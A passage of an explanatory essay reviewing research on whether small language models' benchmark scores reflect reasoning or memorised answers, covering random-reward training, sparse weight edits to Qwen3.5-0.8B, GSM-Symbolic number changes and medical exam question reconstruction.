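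Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a hidden skill in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested two saved versions of OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters, on computer-generated arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of general training, and the other from slightly later, when the model had started training on higher-quality, more task-focused text. They then trained both versions on the same written answers, with the same random rewards.

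When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, while the earlier version rose from 2.5% to 9.5% in its best run. The average gains were 4.5 points for the later version and 0.6 for the earlier one, and identifying the best run requires correct answers. Even so, 500 random updates could hardly create a method for arithmetic from nothing, so the later version must have been close to having one.

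The researchers also replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only an instruction to solve a maths problem. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%.

Random rewards can therefore help even when a model has no stored answers to the test, but such answers may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open. The effect of rewarding wrong answers is also disputed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on answers verified as wrong severely reduced accuracy. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect improved capability.

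Qwen2.5's MATH-500 scores are poor evidence about whether small models reason under either explanation. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B. Their finding doesn't affect the Qwen3 results on long lists of box swaps, because no model could have stored the answers to those.

### Changing 140 weights

A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is a clearer case of ability that was already present. In its thinking mode, it writes a long chain of thought before its answer, but it usually gets stuck repeating itself. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished thinking on only 1 or 2 of the 500 MATH-500 questions and scored 15.4%.

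Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's 873 million weights (parameters) on the model's own correct answers to practice problems. This raised the score to between 39.0% and 45.5%, and fifty example answers were enough. The choice of weights mattered for small edits, since training 1,398 random weights gave only 16.3%, but training 139,750 random weights worked about as well as training selected ones.

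The edits mainly helped the model finish thinking. After Syed changed 1,398 weights, it finished on about 340 of the 500 questions. With thinking mode off, the unedited model scored 41.0% and the edited versions scored about the same (40.2 to 41.4%).

Many of the changed weights multiply a signal that hardly varies from one token to the next. If the signal is always close to μ, changing its outgoing weights by Δ adds roughly μΔ at every token, whatever the question. Syed checked this with an edit confined to four such signals. On 96 questions, the original model scored 11.5% and the edited model 42.7%. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model, without the edit, raised its score to 45.8%. A fixed vector can't contain the answers to particular questions, so those answers must have come from the original model.

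*Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different edit to the same model, made by an AI agent that read and changed the weights directly. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, that edit raised the MATH-500 score from 7.6% to 51.7%. Switching off thinking mode raised it to 48.6%, or 93% of the gain. The edited model also correctly answered some questions on which the unedited model always got stuck. Of these correct answers, 97.7% were to questions that the unedited model also solved in at least one of 32 attempts with different settings.

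The original 15.4% was therefore a poor measure of what the model could do. The model could still have been finishing solutions it remembered rather than reasoning. Syed reports no check for contamination. Yang and colleagues removed 111 test questions that closely resembled problems in the MATH training set, and the edited model still scored 48.2% on the rest. But the remaining questions have also been public for years, and models from the two previous Qwen generations show signs of having seen them. Repeating the experiment on questions written after the model's release would be a much better test.

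### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Another way to look for memorised answers is to change the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers, making 50 versions of each problem. Scores varied between versions of the test and generally fell when the numbers changed. The researchers suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

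Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that chance could explain much of this variation. If a model has probability *p* of getting each of *n* questions right, its score typically varies by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

When a model's accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A model that scores 84% on the original problems and averages 80% on versions with new numbers may therefore just have been lucky on the originals. New numbers can also lower the score by making the arithmetic harder.

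Some of the drops were too large for chance to explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. The accuracy of Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, fell by about 65% across problems with irrelevant clauses like this one.

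Subtracting five is a serious failure, but it isn't a sign of memorised answers. A model that had stored the original answer would have got the new problem right, because the clause doesn't change the total. The subtraction looks more like a heuristic, since the numbers in school problems are usually needed for the answer.

These results are from 2024, and newer small models can ignore some irrelevant material. Gemma 3 mostly ignored Aravindan and Kejriwal's absurd calculations, though those were in the solution, not the question.

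Memorisation and unreliable calculation can produce nearly the same fall in score when a test's numbers are changed. Suppose one model has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can work out half of the rest. It scores 65% with the original numbers and 50% with new ones, because it then has to work out every problem. A second model has memorised nothing, and every problem takes four steps. It gets each step right 90% of the time with the original numbers and 84% of the time with the new ones, which are slightly harder. Its score falls from 66% (0.9⁴) to 50% (0.84⁴).

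Wrong answers to an altered question could help distinguish recall from faulty reasoning. If we change 2²⁴ to 2³⁶ in the question about perfect powers, the correct answer changes from 7 to 8. A model that still answers 7 is probably recalling the original answer, while a model that miscounts the divisors of 36 could give various wrong answers.

A model that stays accurate when the numbers in a question change may still be relying on memory, because it can memorise a method along with the type of question it fits. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions, but stopped writing code when they retold the questions as different stories. It seems to have learned a procedure that works for many numbers, but its choice of procedure depended on the wording.

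### Familiar questions in medical exams

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same questions. They showed 12 models only the answer options for 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the original question for each. Another language model judged whether each attempt matched. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, whose size is not public.

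On average, the models' accuracy was only 7.4 points lower on the questions they couldn't reconstruct than on those they could. If their scores came mostly from memory, the gap should be far larger. Llama's accuracy, calculated from the published shares, was about 74% on the questions it could reconstruct and 62% on the others.

Reconstructing a question from its answer options is only a rough measure of memory. A model may guess the question if the options are distinctive, or it may remember the answer but be unable to produce the question. More capable models reconstructed more questions, possibly because they had memorised more or were better at guessing.

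The researchers also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. Four of the smaller models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, but one has 284 billion. The larger models scored 8.7 points higher on average over a slightly wider set of questions. They were less able than usual to reconstruct the questions that only they got right, so familiarity with the questions doesn't seem to explain their lead.

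The four models below 10 billion parameters had widely different scores. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.9%, above the 87.0% the researchers give for human experts, while Llama scored 67.5%.

Hiding the answer options had a much larger effect than unfamiliarity. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and MedGemma 4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, lost 40 points. The larger models' lead on these questions grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the multiple-choice format had understated the gap between larger and smaller models. Models' advantage on questions they could reconstruct also roughly doubled, to 14.5 points, so familiarity mattered more when they had to produce an answer. But the overall fall doesn't measure memorisation, because a doctor who can rule out three wrong diagnoses may also struggle to name the right one unprompted.
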